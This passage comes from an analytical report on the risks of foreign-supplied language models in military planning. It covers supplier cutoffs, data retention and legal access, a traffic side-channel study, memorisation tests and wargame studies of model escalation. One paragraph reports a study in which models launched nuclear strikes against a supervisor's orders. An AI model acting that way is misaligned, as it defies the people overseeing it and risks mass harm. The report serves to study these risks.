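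The designation lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work. Other federal departments may still use them. This withdrawal was much slower than the one in June. The Pentagon began removing Claude early in the year and was still doing so in late September, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

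Two courts have ruled differently on two related designations. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company would alter the model to stop it doing work the department considered authorised. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought them irrelevant to the legal definition.

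Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, an ABC News report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. She wrote that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers. In the separate California case, Judge Rita Lin had ruled against the government in August, finding that it wanted to make an example of Anthropic and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model.

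The September ruling stands for now, but the litigation is unfinished. Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had made its decision before finding reasons for it. In *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, Foretek (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample.

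The dispute shows that a supplier's terms can limit military use even when the customer is the Pentagon. A smaller foreign defence ministry would probably have less bargaining power. Anthropic's two exclusions would not obviously prevent military staff from comparing plans to defend an island, but work on the sea-denial plan could come close to the weapons exclusion if the plan's drones chose their own targets.

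The dispute also shows that a government can remove a supplier for reasons unrelated to an ally's needs. A contractor that sells similar software to the Pentagon and to a European army might drop Claude from both versions to avoid maintaining two, although no published account reports this happening.

The majority's argument concerned what Anthropic might do in future and is not evidence that the company had secretly altered a model. Henderson's distinction is useful to planners because staff can see an announced refusal and work around it, but a hidden change could distort their results without their knowledge.

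### Starshield in Ukraine and Microsoft in Israel

Ukraine's case involves satellite communications rather than AI, but it affected an army at war. Ukrainian forces use Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, and its military version, Starshield. In mid-October 2026 Starshield terminals began losing their connection when they moved faster than 160 km/h. The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions* reports that the limit took effect overnight without warning and forced troops to cancel combat missions. It also hampered the fast drones Ukraine uses to intercept Russian ones. In WSVN's *Ukraine’s defense ministry says access to Starshield has been restored*, an officer said his side "lost a lot of assets, much more than usual".

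Accounts still differ on who ordered the limit. According to *What is going on with SpaceX's Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine?*, a Reuters explainer, Reuters's sources said the order came from inside the White House, while the Wall Street Journal's said Musk gave it personally. Musk first said the US military and ultimately the president decided such limits. President Trump denied involvement, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the decision belonged to SpaceX. The Korea Times' *Ukraine says Starshield back to normal; Musk says Kyiv violated terms* (2026) reports that on 24 October, as Ukraine confirmed that full speed was back, Musk accused its military of breaking Starlink's terms with offensive drone strikes and said the "loophole was closed last week".

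The restriction began while Trump was pressing Kyiv to stop attacking Russian oil refineries, so it looked like leverage. But the timing does not prove the motive, and Ukraine did not use Starshield on the drones that attacked refineries. The uncertainty was a problem for Ukrainian officials, who had to negotiate without knowing who could lift the limit and twice heard that service had returned while the limit was still in place.

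The Microsoft case is a closer parallel to losing access to cloud-based AI. In September 2025 the company disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, several weeks after press reports that Israeli military intelligence had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft made the decision itself, citing terms of service that prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. The reports gave the unit some warning, which Anthropic's customers did not have in June. The disabled services supported intelligence work, and nothing suggests that they were used to draft or wargame plans.

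### Four forms of withdrawal and Palantir's assurance

A supplier can stop supporting a system in several ways, which take effect at different speeds. The timings below are estimates based on how such systems work.

| Form of withdrawal | What happens | When staff would notice | Example from the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote off switch | Someone outside disables or slows the running system | Within minutes or hours | Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Microsoft's services; Starshield, in part |
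| Expired licence | Permission to use the software ends, and the software may lock itself | On the expiry date, or when a government revokes permission | None, though the June order worked through a licence requirement |
| Ended updates | The software keeps running without security fixes, new data connections or newer models | After weeks or months | None |
| Withdrawn support staff | The supplier's engineers stop repairing and adjusting the system | At the next fault or change | None |

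The best-known assurance that access could not be cut off came during the Starshield dispute. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British and European business, said of the Maven system that NATO uses, "There are no kill switches." The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026) reports that he also told Reuters that neither Palantir nor the US government could turn it off remotely, and that customers could operate it without the company's help.

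Mosley's assurance is most convincing on the remote off switch, because software on a customer's own isolated servers can keep running when the supplier disconnects, whereas Ukraine's terminals depend on satellites that SpaceX controls. But Mosley was speaking for the seller, and someone independent of Palantir would have to inspect the code and network connections to confirm his claim. Maven also accepts tools from other companies. If one of them hosts its language model on its own computers, that company or its government could switch the model off while Maven kept running. Officers would still see their units on the map but might get no help with courses of action.

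A customer could also lose access when its licence expires. Poland's contract for Maven lasts five years, and Britain's agreement with Palantir lasts three. Mosley says that customers have full operational control of software they have bought, but he is not quoted on what they may do with it when a contract ends. If the software locks itself on its expiry date, the customer would lose access automatically. If only the contract forbids further use, a government in a crisis could keep the system running and argue about it later.

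The assurance does not cover updates, because control over the current version does not entitle a customer to later ones. A planning system without updates would still work at the start of a crisis. Over the following months, it would accumulate unpatched security flaws and might become unable to read data from allies who had upgraded their systems. An export order could stop updates even if Palantir wanted to keep supplying the customer.

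Mosley said that customers decide whether Palantir employees help run the system, and that any who do are citizens of the customer's country with the necessary security clearance. This makes it less likely that Washington could call them home. But the June directive barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's models, and a similar nationality-based order against Palantir could stop its Polish engineers in Poland from getting the technical help they needed. Germany's Vice Admiral Daum has ruled out giving industry personnel access to national datasets. A force that can run its system under that rule has less to lose if the supplier's staff leave.

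### If access ends in the second week

In the island example, suppose a real crisis has begun and the ministry wants to compare its three plans again using current information. Its hosted model can play 20 games a day, so playing 100 games for each plan should take 15 days. The supplier's government cuts off access on the evening of day 10, when the staff has finished the games for the garrison and counter-landing plans but has not started on sea denial.

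A different model could play the missing hundred games in five days, but the results would not be comparable with the earlier ones, because changing the opponent can greatly change a plan's success rate, as it did in Huang and colleagues' tests. If sea denial did well against the substitute, the staff couldn't tell whether the plan was better or the substitute played the invader less well. The staff would have to play all 300 games again, and would finish on day 25 even if a substitute were ready the next morning.

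Waiting could take longer. If the interruption lasted 19 days, as in June, access would return on day 29 and the staff would finish on day 33. The returning model might also screen requests differently, as Fable 5 did, and leave an older model to choose some of the invader's moves. Fable 5 notified users when it did this, but a ministry whose software discarded such notices could fail to notice that two models had played the invader across its hundred games.

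The delay might matter less than the timing suggests. Commanders have long chosen between plans without language models, and the ministry would still have its own combat simulation, two finished sets of games and officers who know the island. The danger is greater if the staff is out of practice at doing the work by hand, or if the supplier holds the only copies of the prompts and game records. A partial restriction would be harder to manage than a complete cutoff. If the model slowed to five games a day, the staff might keep waiting for it to recover, as Ukrainian units did with Starshield.

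If the ministry ran an open-weight model on its own computers during the same crisis, no outsider could stop the games, and the staff would finish on day 15 as planned.

### How often this happens

These cases cannot show how often military customers lose access. They became public because the services were famous or the disputes were bitter. A ministry that lost a planning tool, or changed its policy after a private threat, would have good reason to keep it secret. All the suppliers are American, perhaps because many countries buy American technology and the American press reports on it freely. The cases therefore cannot show whether a Chinese or French supplier would be more reliable.

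Calculating a rate also requires the number of customers and the years they have gone without an interruption. Even a good record would be weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If ten ministries had each used a foreign planning model for three years without losing access, those 30 years would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an annual risk as high as about 9.5% for each ministry, because 0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05.

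That calculation assumes the ministries' risks are independent, but the June directive cut off every customer on the same evening. If all ten ministries depended on one government's decisions, their record would be closer to three years of observation than to 30. By the same calculation, the annual risk could then be as high as 63%. A second supplier in the same country would help against one company's terms of use, but not against a government order covering both.

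## What planning queries reveal and who can read them

A foreign supplier can pose a risk even if it keeps its service running, because a hosted model receives everything planners send it, including their questions, any documents they paste in and their corrections to its answers. How much an outsider learns depends on who can read this material along the way and how long it stays readable.

### One query's path

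Suppose an officer in the island example types, "The garrison plan assumes twelve days' warning. What would the invader do if we had six?" System administrators on the ministry's network can read the question. If the officer uses a foreign planning platform with a built-in language model, the platform company's maintenance staff may be able to read it too.

The question then travels to the supplier over an encrypted connection. The network operator can't read the words but can see when the message passed, where it went and how large it was. The supplier's computers must decrypt the question before the model can process it. The ministry then relies on the supplier's rules to protect the text, unless a technique such as confidential computing keeps it from the supplier's staff.

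Those computers may belong to a cloud company instead of the model's developer. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, sells access to other companies' models. According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers can choose a setting under which Amazon neither stores their requests nor shares them with the model's maker. Some newer models, including some of Anthropic's, don't work with this setting. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the text stored for those Anthropic models stays in the cloud company's systems when customers use Bedrock or Google's platform, but Anthropic holds it when they use its own service. Two ministries using the same model could therefore leave their plans with different companies.

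Next, a program usually scans the queries for signs of misuse, and the supplier may pass suspicious ones to a person. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after a safety system flags them, and a tamper-proof log records every access. Anthropic looks for patterns such as hundreds of slight variations on a single prompt, a known kind of jailbreak. Planning staff who run the same plan a hundred times with small changes would produce a similar pattern, so ordinary wargaming could conceivably lead a foreign employee to read parts of a defence plan.

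Engineers who maintain a service may also have access to its data, possibly from another country. In 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission fined the Chinese-owned video app TikTok €530 million in a case about European users' data that staff in China could open remotely. Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland fines TikTok €530 million for data transfers to China* reports that TikTok also told the regulator it had stored some of this data on servers in China, contrary to its earlier evidence. The case shows why a promise to use a European data centre doesn't settle who can read the data. Germany's refusal to let industry personnel handle national datasets would prevent such access.

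When a supplier deletes a question from its main log, a copy may remain in the previous night's backup, so a contract has to cover both.

### How long Anthropic keeps queries

Anthropic's terms for its newest models show how quickly retention rules can change. Some business customers had agreements for zero data retention, under which the company stores no prompts or answers after the model replies. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it did not offer this option with it and required 30 days' retention on every platform. It argued that its systems can detect some misuse, including state-sponsored espionage, only by comparing many requests.

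Customers objected that the rule made it difficult to use the best models with sensitive information. In September Anthropic began to relax it, as Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The headline overstates the change, because in late November Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gave 30 days as the default minimum for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Eligible customers could temporarily use zero retention for their own internal applications while Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Anthropic can withdraw the temporary option, and its real-time screening applies whether or not a customer uses it.

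The *Covered Models* terms do not treat governments separately. Anthropic can authorise exceptions, so a defence contract might allow zero retention from the start or require longer retention for the government's own auditors. A ministry that uses the model through a contractor would have to read the contractor's agreement to find out.

Some features also store material when the customer has a zero-retention agreement. These were Anthropic's periods in November 2026:

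| Type of use | How long Anthropic keeps the material |
|---|---|
| Older models under a zero-retention agreement | Not stored after the model replies |
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | At least 30 days by default |
| Batch processing, which handles many queries together | 29 days |
| Uploaded files | Until the customer deletes them or they expire |
| Sessions with agents that Anthropic hosts | Until the customer deletes them |
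| Sessions that safety systems flag | Up to two years |

Batch processing suits wargaming because it can run hundreds of games overnight, but it also leaves a record. Officers who use personal subscriptions, as some did in the Army War College game, are covered by consumer terms, which do not include zero retention.

### What American and Chinese law can require

Stored queries are a greater risk when a government can demand them. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" when they receive a valid legal order, wherever the data is stored. Keeping queries in an American company's data centre in Paris therefore does not by itself protect them from a US order.

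The CLOUD Act is meant for criminal investigations, and a judge must find probable cause of a crime before issuing a warrant for the content of messages. A US agency that wanted an ally's war plans for intelligence purposes would rely on other powers, such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. A ministry that asks its supplier only about the CLOUD Act could miss the more relevant law.

Much of the legal argument over the act's reach concerns the word "control". A US parent company may be able to order its German subsidiary to hand over a file, but the subsidiary can reply that German or EU law forbids it. If only the customer holds the encryption keys, the supplier might obey the order and still produce only unreadable text. This helps protect stored records, but not a question that the supplier must decrypt to answer. According to Computer Weekly, a committee of British MPs concerned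 about public services, not military planning, has asked the government how it would protect citizens' data if Washington used the act.

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, in force since June 2017, is broader and vaguer. It obliges all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with" the intelligence agencies in accordance with the law, according to the English version a Canadian MP quoted in a hearing transcribed on openparliament.ca. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* also quotes Article 16, which allows intelligence officials to question organisations and "read or collect relevant files".

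Readings of Article 7 differ on what it adds and whom it covers. A 2017 Lawfare analysis saw signs of a shift from "defense" to "offense", because the law creates positive duties to help gather intelligence. The Swedish study *Kinas underrättelselag* (Carlsson, 2025) compares the law with its draft. The draft listed companies, political parties and other bodies, while the final version uses only "organisations", which Carlsson takes as a deliberate choice to include them all. She concludes that the law can also extend to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. On that reading, a Chinese AI developer could not escape the duty by serving a European ministry through a European subsidiary.

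Gu Bin, a Chinese legal scholar, argued in the Financial Times that Westerners often misunderstand this article of China's intelligence law. He accepted that it obliges citizens to support intelligence work but denied that it authorises pre-emptive action. The Diplomat (2019) replied that his defence might lead readers to the opposite conclusion. TikTok likewise maintains that Chinese law does not apply to data its staff access remotely, although its own assessment for the Irish regulator listed the intelligence law among those that differ materially from EU standards.

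Carlsson adds that Chinese companies had little ability to refuse the authorities even before 2017. She thinks the law mostly confirmed existing practice, so its wording matters less. An American supplier has a better chance of resisting its government in court, as Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon show, but it would still have to obey if it lost. If a ministry runs an open-weight model behind an air gap, the foreign developer receives no queries that either law could force it to hand over.

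### DeepSeek's open database and its transfers to ByteDance

A supplier can also expose queries through carelessness. In January 2025 researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz examined DeepSeek's public web addresses and, within minutes, found a database that anyone on the internet could open without a password (Fortune, 2025). It held more than a million log entries dating from 6 January, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys for software access. A visitor could have taken full control of the database.

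Wiz limited its search for ethical reasons, and DeepSeek promptly secured the database after Wiz reported the exposure. Wiz did not say whether anyone else had found it first. For a ministry, an exposed database could be worse than a legal demand, since a rival could read the logs without any influence over the supplier.

South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had been sending users' prompts to another company. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data* identifies the recipient as Volcano, a cloud platform owned by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. DeepSeek said it used the platform to fix security weaknesses and improve the app. The regulator considered sending the prompts unnecessary and told DeepSeek to have them destroyed.

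DeepSeek said it had blocked new transfers of prompts. Asia Business Daily gives the date as 10 March 2025, while The Express Tribune's *South Korea accuses China's DeepSeek of transferring data without consent* gives 10 April. Users had also been unable to opt out of having their prompts used for AI training until DeepSeek added that option. DeepSeek partly accepted the regulator's recommendations and resumed downloads in South Korea on 28 April, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The case suggests that a ministry should ask its supplier for a list of subcontractors, because a careful review of DeepSeek alone could have missed ByteDance.

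Neither incident is known to have involved military plans, and there appears to be no public case of one state reading another's war plans through a language model. This is only mildly reassuring, because a government that had done so would keep it secret and the victim might never notice.

### Reading the topic from encrypted traffic

An outsider who can't get into the supplier's systems may still learn something from the encrypted connection. Chatbots usually send an answer piece by piece while the model is still writing it. The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Standard encryption hides the letters but preserves the length:

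encrypted size = original size + a constant.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), two Microsoft researchers, tested whether the sizes and timing of these pieces reveal the topic of a conversation. They used 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and sent each version to 28 commercial models 100 times, mixed with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the recorded traffic and tested them on versions of the question not used in training.

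The paper's main score combines the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic with the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier finds. A perfect classifier scores 100%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The paper's text says above 98% for those 17, but its detailed results show only 13 models at or above that level. The best classifier scored 82–84% for Google's models and 71–78% for Amazon's.

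McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms. They rightly urge caution about this projection. Their published percentages are consistent with a test on about 2,340 unrelated conversations. Even with no false alarms in a sample of that size, the true rate could be as high as about 13 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the observer would get roughly 64 false alarms for every money-laundering conversation it found.

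Someone watching a planning staff's own connection has an easier task because more of the traffic is relevant. If one conversation in ten concerned the sea-denial plan, and the observer again found a fifth of them, then at the same pessimistic error rate about 95% of the flagged conversations would be about the plan. But a sea-denial plan probably resembles a garrison plan much more than a question about money laundering resembles a random Quora question, and McDonald and Bar Or did not test topics that similar.

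The two researchers began warning suppliers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other suppliers declined to act, and several did not respond. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each piece of an answer. On GPT-4o mini, hosted by Microsoft, this lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. The researchers think even this drop is probably enough to remove the practical risk from current methods, but they expect attacks to improve, since their classifiers became more accurate with more training data.

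Grouping tokens before sending them was a highly effective defence for most of the models tested, though not for GPT-4o mini. Planners rarely need to watch an answer appear word by word, so a ministry could request the whole answer at once. An observer would then see only its total length and how long it took.

### Thirty runs on warning time

A series of queries can reveal more than any one of them. Suppose the ministry's staff plays the garrison plan 30 times on a hosted model and changes only the warning time, the number of days between the first clear sign of an invasion and the landing. The first ten runs use warning times of 3, 6, 9 and so on up to 30 days. The garrison holds with 12 days or more and falls with 9 or fewer, so the staff uses the other 20 runs to test 10 and 11 days.

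The staff has shared no planning document, only short descriptions of each game. Under 30-day retention, however, all 30 games could be stored in the same log, and anyone who reads the prompts in order can see which assumption the staff doubts. The answers also show roughly where the plan starts to fail. A rival would learn that it should try to hide its preparations until about ten days before the landing. If the ministry depends on an ally's satellites for warning, a supplier from that country might infer that the ministry doubts the warning will come in time.

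The observer could misread the pattern. Analysts routinely vary assumptions, and they may start with warning time because it is easy to change. The 20 runs on just two values are harder to dismiss as routine.

To hide its interest in the warning time, the staff could study five other assumptions just as closely. That would take 180 games, or nine days at 20 games a day, compared with a day and a half for the original 30. Alternatively, the staff could leave the warning time out of the prompts and apply it in its own simulation, but then the model could not adapt the invader's moves to it. Someone who saw only the encrypted traffic would learn much less, perhaps only that the staff had run 30 similar games in two days.

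### Exercise data inside a model's weights

When a ministry gives a foreign firm its exercise records for fine-tuning, the firm has both the records and a model trained on them. Language models can memorise parts of their training text and reproduce them word for word. Larger models tend to memorise more, and passages that appear many times are more likely to be memorised. Exercise records are vulnerable because they often repeat the same unit names, stock levels and timetables, and fine-tuning may go through a small dataset several times.

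Deleting the records therefore doesn't remove everything the firm has learned. If the firm keeps the weights, its staff can query the model as often as they like. If it reuses the model for another customer, that customer might recover passages too. LoRA, the method that Huang and colleagues used, makes it easier to separate what the model learned from the rest of the model, because the additional numbers it trains can be kept in their own file. A contract could require the firm to hand over that file and delete its copies, though the ministry would struggle to prove that none remained.

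Ordinary queries do not create this risk if the supplier doesn't train on them. Anthropic promises never to use retained data for training without the customer's express permission. But a customer who signs a fine-tuning contract gives that permission for the records it covers.

A ministry can measure memorisation with an invented secret, which researchers call a canary. Before handing over the records, it might add the sentence "The northern depot's code is 4821". After training, the tester checks how probable the model finds that sentence with each of the 10,000 possible four-digit codes, and ranks them from most to least probable. A standard measure, called exposure, is

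exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the inserted code).

If 4821 comes first, exposure is log₂(10,000), or about 13.3, which is strong evidence that the model has memorised it. If the code ranks 5,000th, exposure is 1, about what guessing would produce. One canary could score low by luck, so the ministry would need several, some inserted once and others repeated as often as real unit names. The test also requires the model's probabilities, which some hosted services don't provide, so the contract would need to guarantee access to them. A good result would apply only to the kinds of text the canaries resemble. A ministry that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own computers may find just as much memorisation, but the foreign developer would not hold the resulting weights.

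## Simulated crises: whether models from different makers recommend different actions

A foreign-built model can damage a ministry's planning by giving slanted advice, even if it leaks nothing. Researchers look for unplanned bias in such advice by testing models in simulated crises. They describe a situation, offer a list of possible actions, repeat the test many times and count how often each model chooses force.

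Testing whether a maker's nationality matters would require giving several models from each country the same crisis, described in the same words. Such experiments are rare. Most studies compare only American models, but they still show how much models can differ when their makers are subject to the same government.

### The first experiments, from 2024

Most later work imitates an experiment by Rivera and colleagues, which Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. Copies of a single model played eight fictional nations, each with its own history and goals. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 actions, each scored from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. The simulations began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis, and the researchers ran each one ten times.

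The five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare outliers that appeared with most of the models. The most escalatory model was a version of GPT-4 without the last stage of training, in which people score a model's answers and the developer rewards the ones they prefer. This stage may therefore affect how readily a model escalates, whatever country its developer is in.

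*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people playing the same wargame. In 48 teams, 214 national security experts advised the US president during a fictional standoff between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions. Three OpenAI models played it 80 times in each configuration, and in each game one model wrote the discussion and decisions of a whole six-person team.

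A statistical test found no clear difference between GPT-3.5 and the experts in how often they chose 16 of the 21 actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, the test could have missed moderate differences. The models also differed from each other, with GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at the Chinese boats and the other two leaning towards intelligence gathering and cyber operations. One American company made all three, so the maker's nationality can't explain the differences between them.

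Lamparth and colleagues also added the president's priorities to the briefing: to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis. GPT-3.5 then fired at the Chinese boats more often, despite the instruction to avoid escalation, perhaps because protecting American lives came first on the list.

These models are now old, but newer ones have shown similar behaviour. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* summarises a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 models, including OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. In the study's simulations, models took catastrophic actions without instructions and even launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning ability did not remove the risk.

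### Kenneth Payne's nuclear crisis games

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer American models play rival nuclear powers against each other in 21 games totalling 329 turns. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw the options described in words, without numbers ranking their severity.

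All three models used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in most of their games: Claude in 12 of 14 (86%), Gemini in 11 (79%) and GPT-5.2 in 9 (64%). Each model played 12 games against rivals and one against itself, which counts twice because the model played both sides. If all three models were equally likely to use these weapons, chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between Claude and GPT-5.2 more than a third of the time.

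All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because Payne's game sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to simulate accidents. No model picked any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing.

Deadlines changed one model's behaviour much more than the choice of model changed the results. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline, and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the particular scenarios they belonged to. Still, the result matters for the ministry in the island example, whose games last five turns. If the model is told in the prompt that the fifth turn is the last, it might play an invader who risks everything on that turn. Otherwise it might play a more patient invader, and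 a different plan could come out best.

### Bias by country and region

Bias in military advice can also depend on which country a question names. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a much larger scale. The benchmark is a joint project of CSIS and Scale AI, the company that leads the Pentagon's Thunderforge planning prototype. Experts wrote 400 short scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. They then swapped the countries in the scenarios to produce 66,473 questions, each with two or three possible answers.

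The researchers gave the questions to seven models. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models from Meta recommended significantly more escalation than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The most escalatory group contained one Chinese model and two American ones. The study also included a French model, Mistral AI's Mixtral, but one model each from France and China is too few to represent either country's industry.

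All seven models showed some bias between countries. They often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Jensen and colleagues do not claim that either kind of advice was correct, because the scenarios have no agreed right answers.

Some of the difference between countries could arise because they were not all given the same questions. In one published scenario, a government must decide whether to intervene against a weaker state whose reforms threaten its companies. The United States is the possible intervener in six of the nine country pairs, Russia in two, Britain in one and China in none. Other scenarios use other pairs, and the team balanced its main countries within each of the four topics, but using a simple average for each country would still partly mean comparing different questions. Comparing two countries only on scenarios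 they both face would be safer.

If the bias is real, it could affect how a model plays both sides of the island games. A model that recommends restraint to a named rival would play the invader too cautiously, which would make all three defence plans look better than they are. The same model might advise the defender to act too aggressively if it associated the ministry's country with Britain or the United States. The staff could check for this by running the same game with the names swapped.

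*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* tested three American models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, in a simulated air war involving unnamed nations. The war was set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, and only the region changed. Each model played 30 games, ten per region. In each game, the same model played all six nations, and each nation took three actions on each of 14 turns.

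The main measure was the number of strikes on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals. The laws of war forbid these strikes. The intervals below show the uncertainty in each average.

| Model | Civilian strikes per game | 95% interval | Games with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | 2.03 to 4.91 | About two-thirds |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | 0.41 to 2.59 | About one-third |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | 0.11 to 1.69 | About one-sixth |

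Six nations taking three actions over 14 turns make 252 actions per game, so even Llama's civilian strikes were only about 1.4% of the total. A planner reading a few of its recommendations could easily see no such strikes. The expected number of civilian casualties per strike on civilian or dual-use targets, such as ports and power stations, rose from about 17 in the first four turns to 28 in the last five. Testing each model with a single question would miss this increase.

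Region made no detectable difference to the number of civilian strikes, but there were some differences for dual-use targets. Gemini struck these 82% more often in the Middle East than in the South China Sea, and Llama struck them 48% more often in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. Most other regional comparisons showed no clear difference, but with ten games per model in each region, only large differences would have been detectable.

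### American, Chinese and European models in the same crisis

Two experiments from 2026 come closer to the comparison a ministry would want. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models from three countries. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country in the tenth and final round of a contest over a fictional resource. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so launching always guaranteed victory. The model's side was losing badly in one version, level with the opponent in another, and winning so easily in the third that it did not need to launch.

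Touchent ran each version 30 times per model in each of four languages. These are the percentages of English runs in which the models recommended a launch:

| Model | Maker and country | Losing | Level | Winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, US | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic, US | 97 | 93 | 40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic, US | 10 | 33 | 7 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | Google, US | 100 | 100 | 53 |
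| Gemini Flash 3 | Google, US | 93 | 88 | 79 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI, US | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral AI, France | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba, China | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek, China | 100 | 83 | 100 |

The models' choices did not divide neatly by country. The only models that often held back when winning were American, but GPT-5.2, also American, launched every time in that position, as the French and Chinese models did. Differences within one company could be just as large. When the sides were level, Claude Opus never launched and Claude Sonnet launched in 93% of runs. A ministry could therefore predict almost nothing about a model's recommendations here from knowing only that Anthropic made it.

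The high launch rates are less alarming than they look, because the prompt presented the contest as an academic game, told the model that its leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or law. A model that launched was following its instructions. The experiment therefore measures whether a model adds moral limits that its instructions left out. That is useful to know, but the differences between models might be much smaller for a staff whose prompts include the laws of war.

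The language of the prompt mattered for some models. When the sides were level, Claude Sonnet's launch rate fell from 93% in English to 17% in Japanese, but only to 90% in French. In the winning version, it fell from 40% to zero in both other languages. Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. The model launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% in Japanese. Touchent suggests this is because Japanese text about nuclear weapons carries stronger associations with human suffering. Two allied staffs could ask the same model the same question in different languages and get different advice.

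The other experiment is broader but much less reliable. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) simulated a crisis over American pressure to acquire Greenland. Eight models (four American, three Chinese and one French) took turns playing the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. Each game had five rounds, and in each round every player chose one of eight actions. Four of these counted as escalation: military threats, economic pressure, aggressive statements and threats to leave an alliance.

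In English, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 escalated least, in 8.4% of its decisions, and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, escalated most, in 31.7%. Across all languages, the order from most to least escalatory was Kimi, GLM (Chinese), Grok (American), Mistral (French), DeepSeek (Chinese), Gemini, GPT and Claude (all American). Adl and Williams report a modest but highly significant difference between Chinese and Western models. Their test uses tens of thousands of decisions, but a comparison by national origin has a sample of only eight models. The Chinese models rank first, second and fifth, for a total of 8. If origin made no difference, their ranks would add up to 8 or less in 4 of 56 possible combinations, or about 7% of the time.

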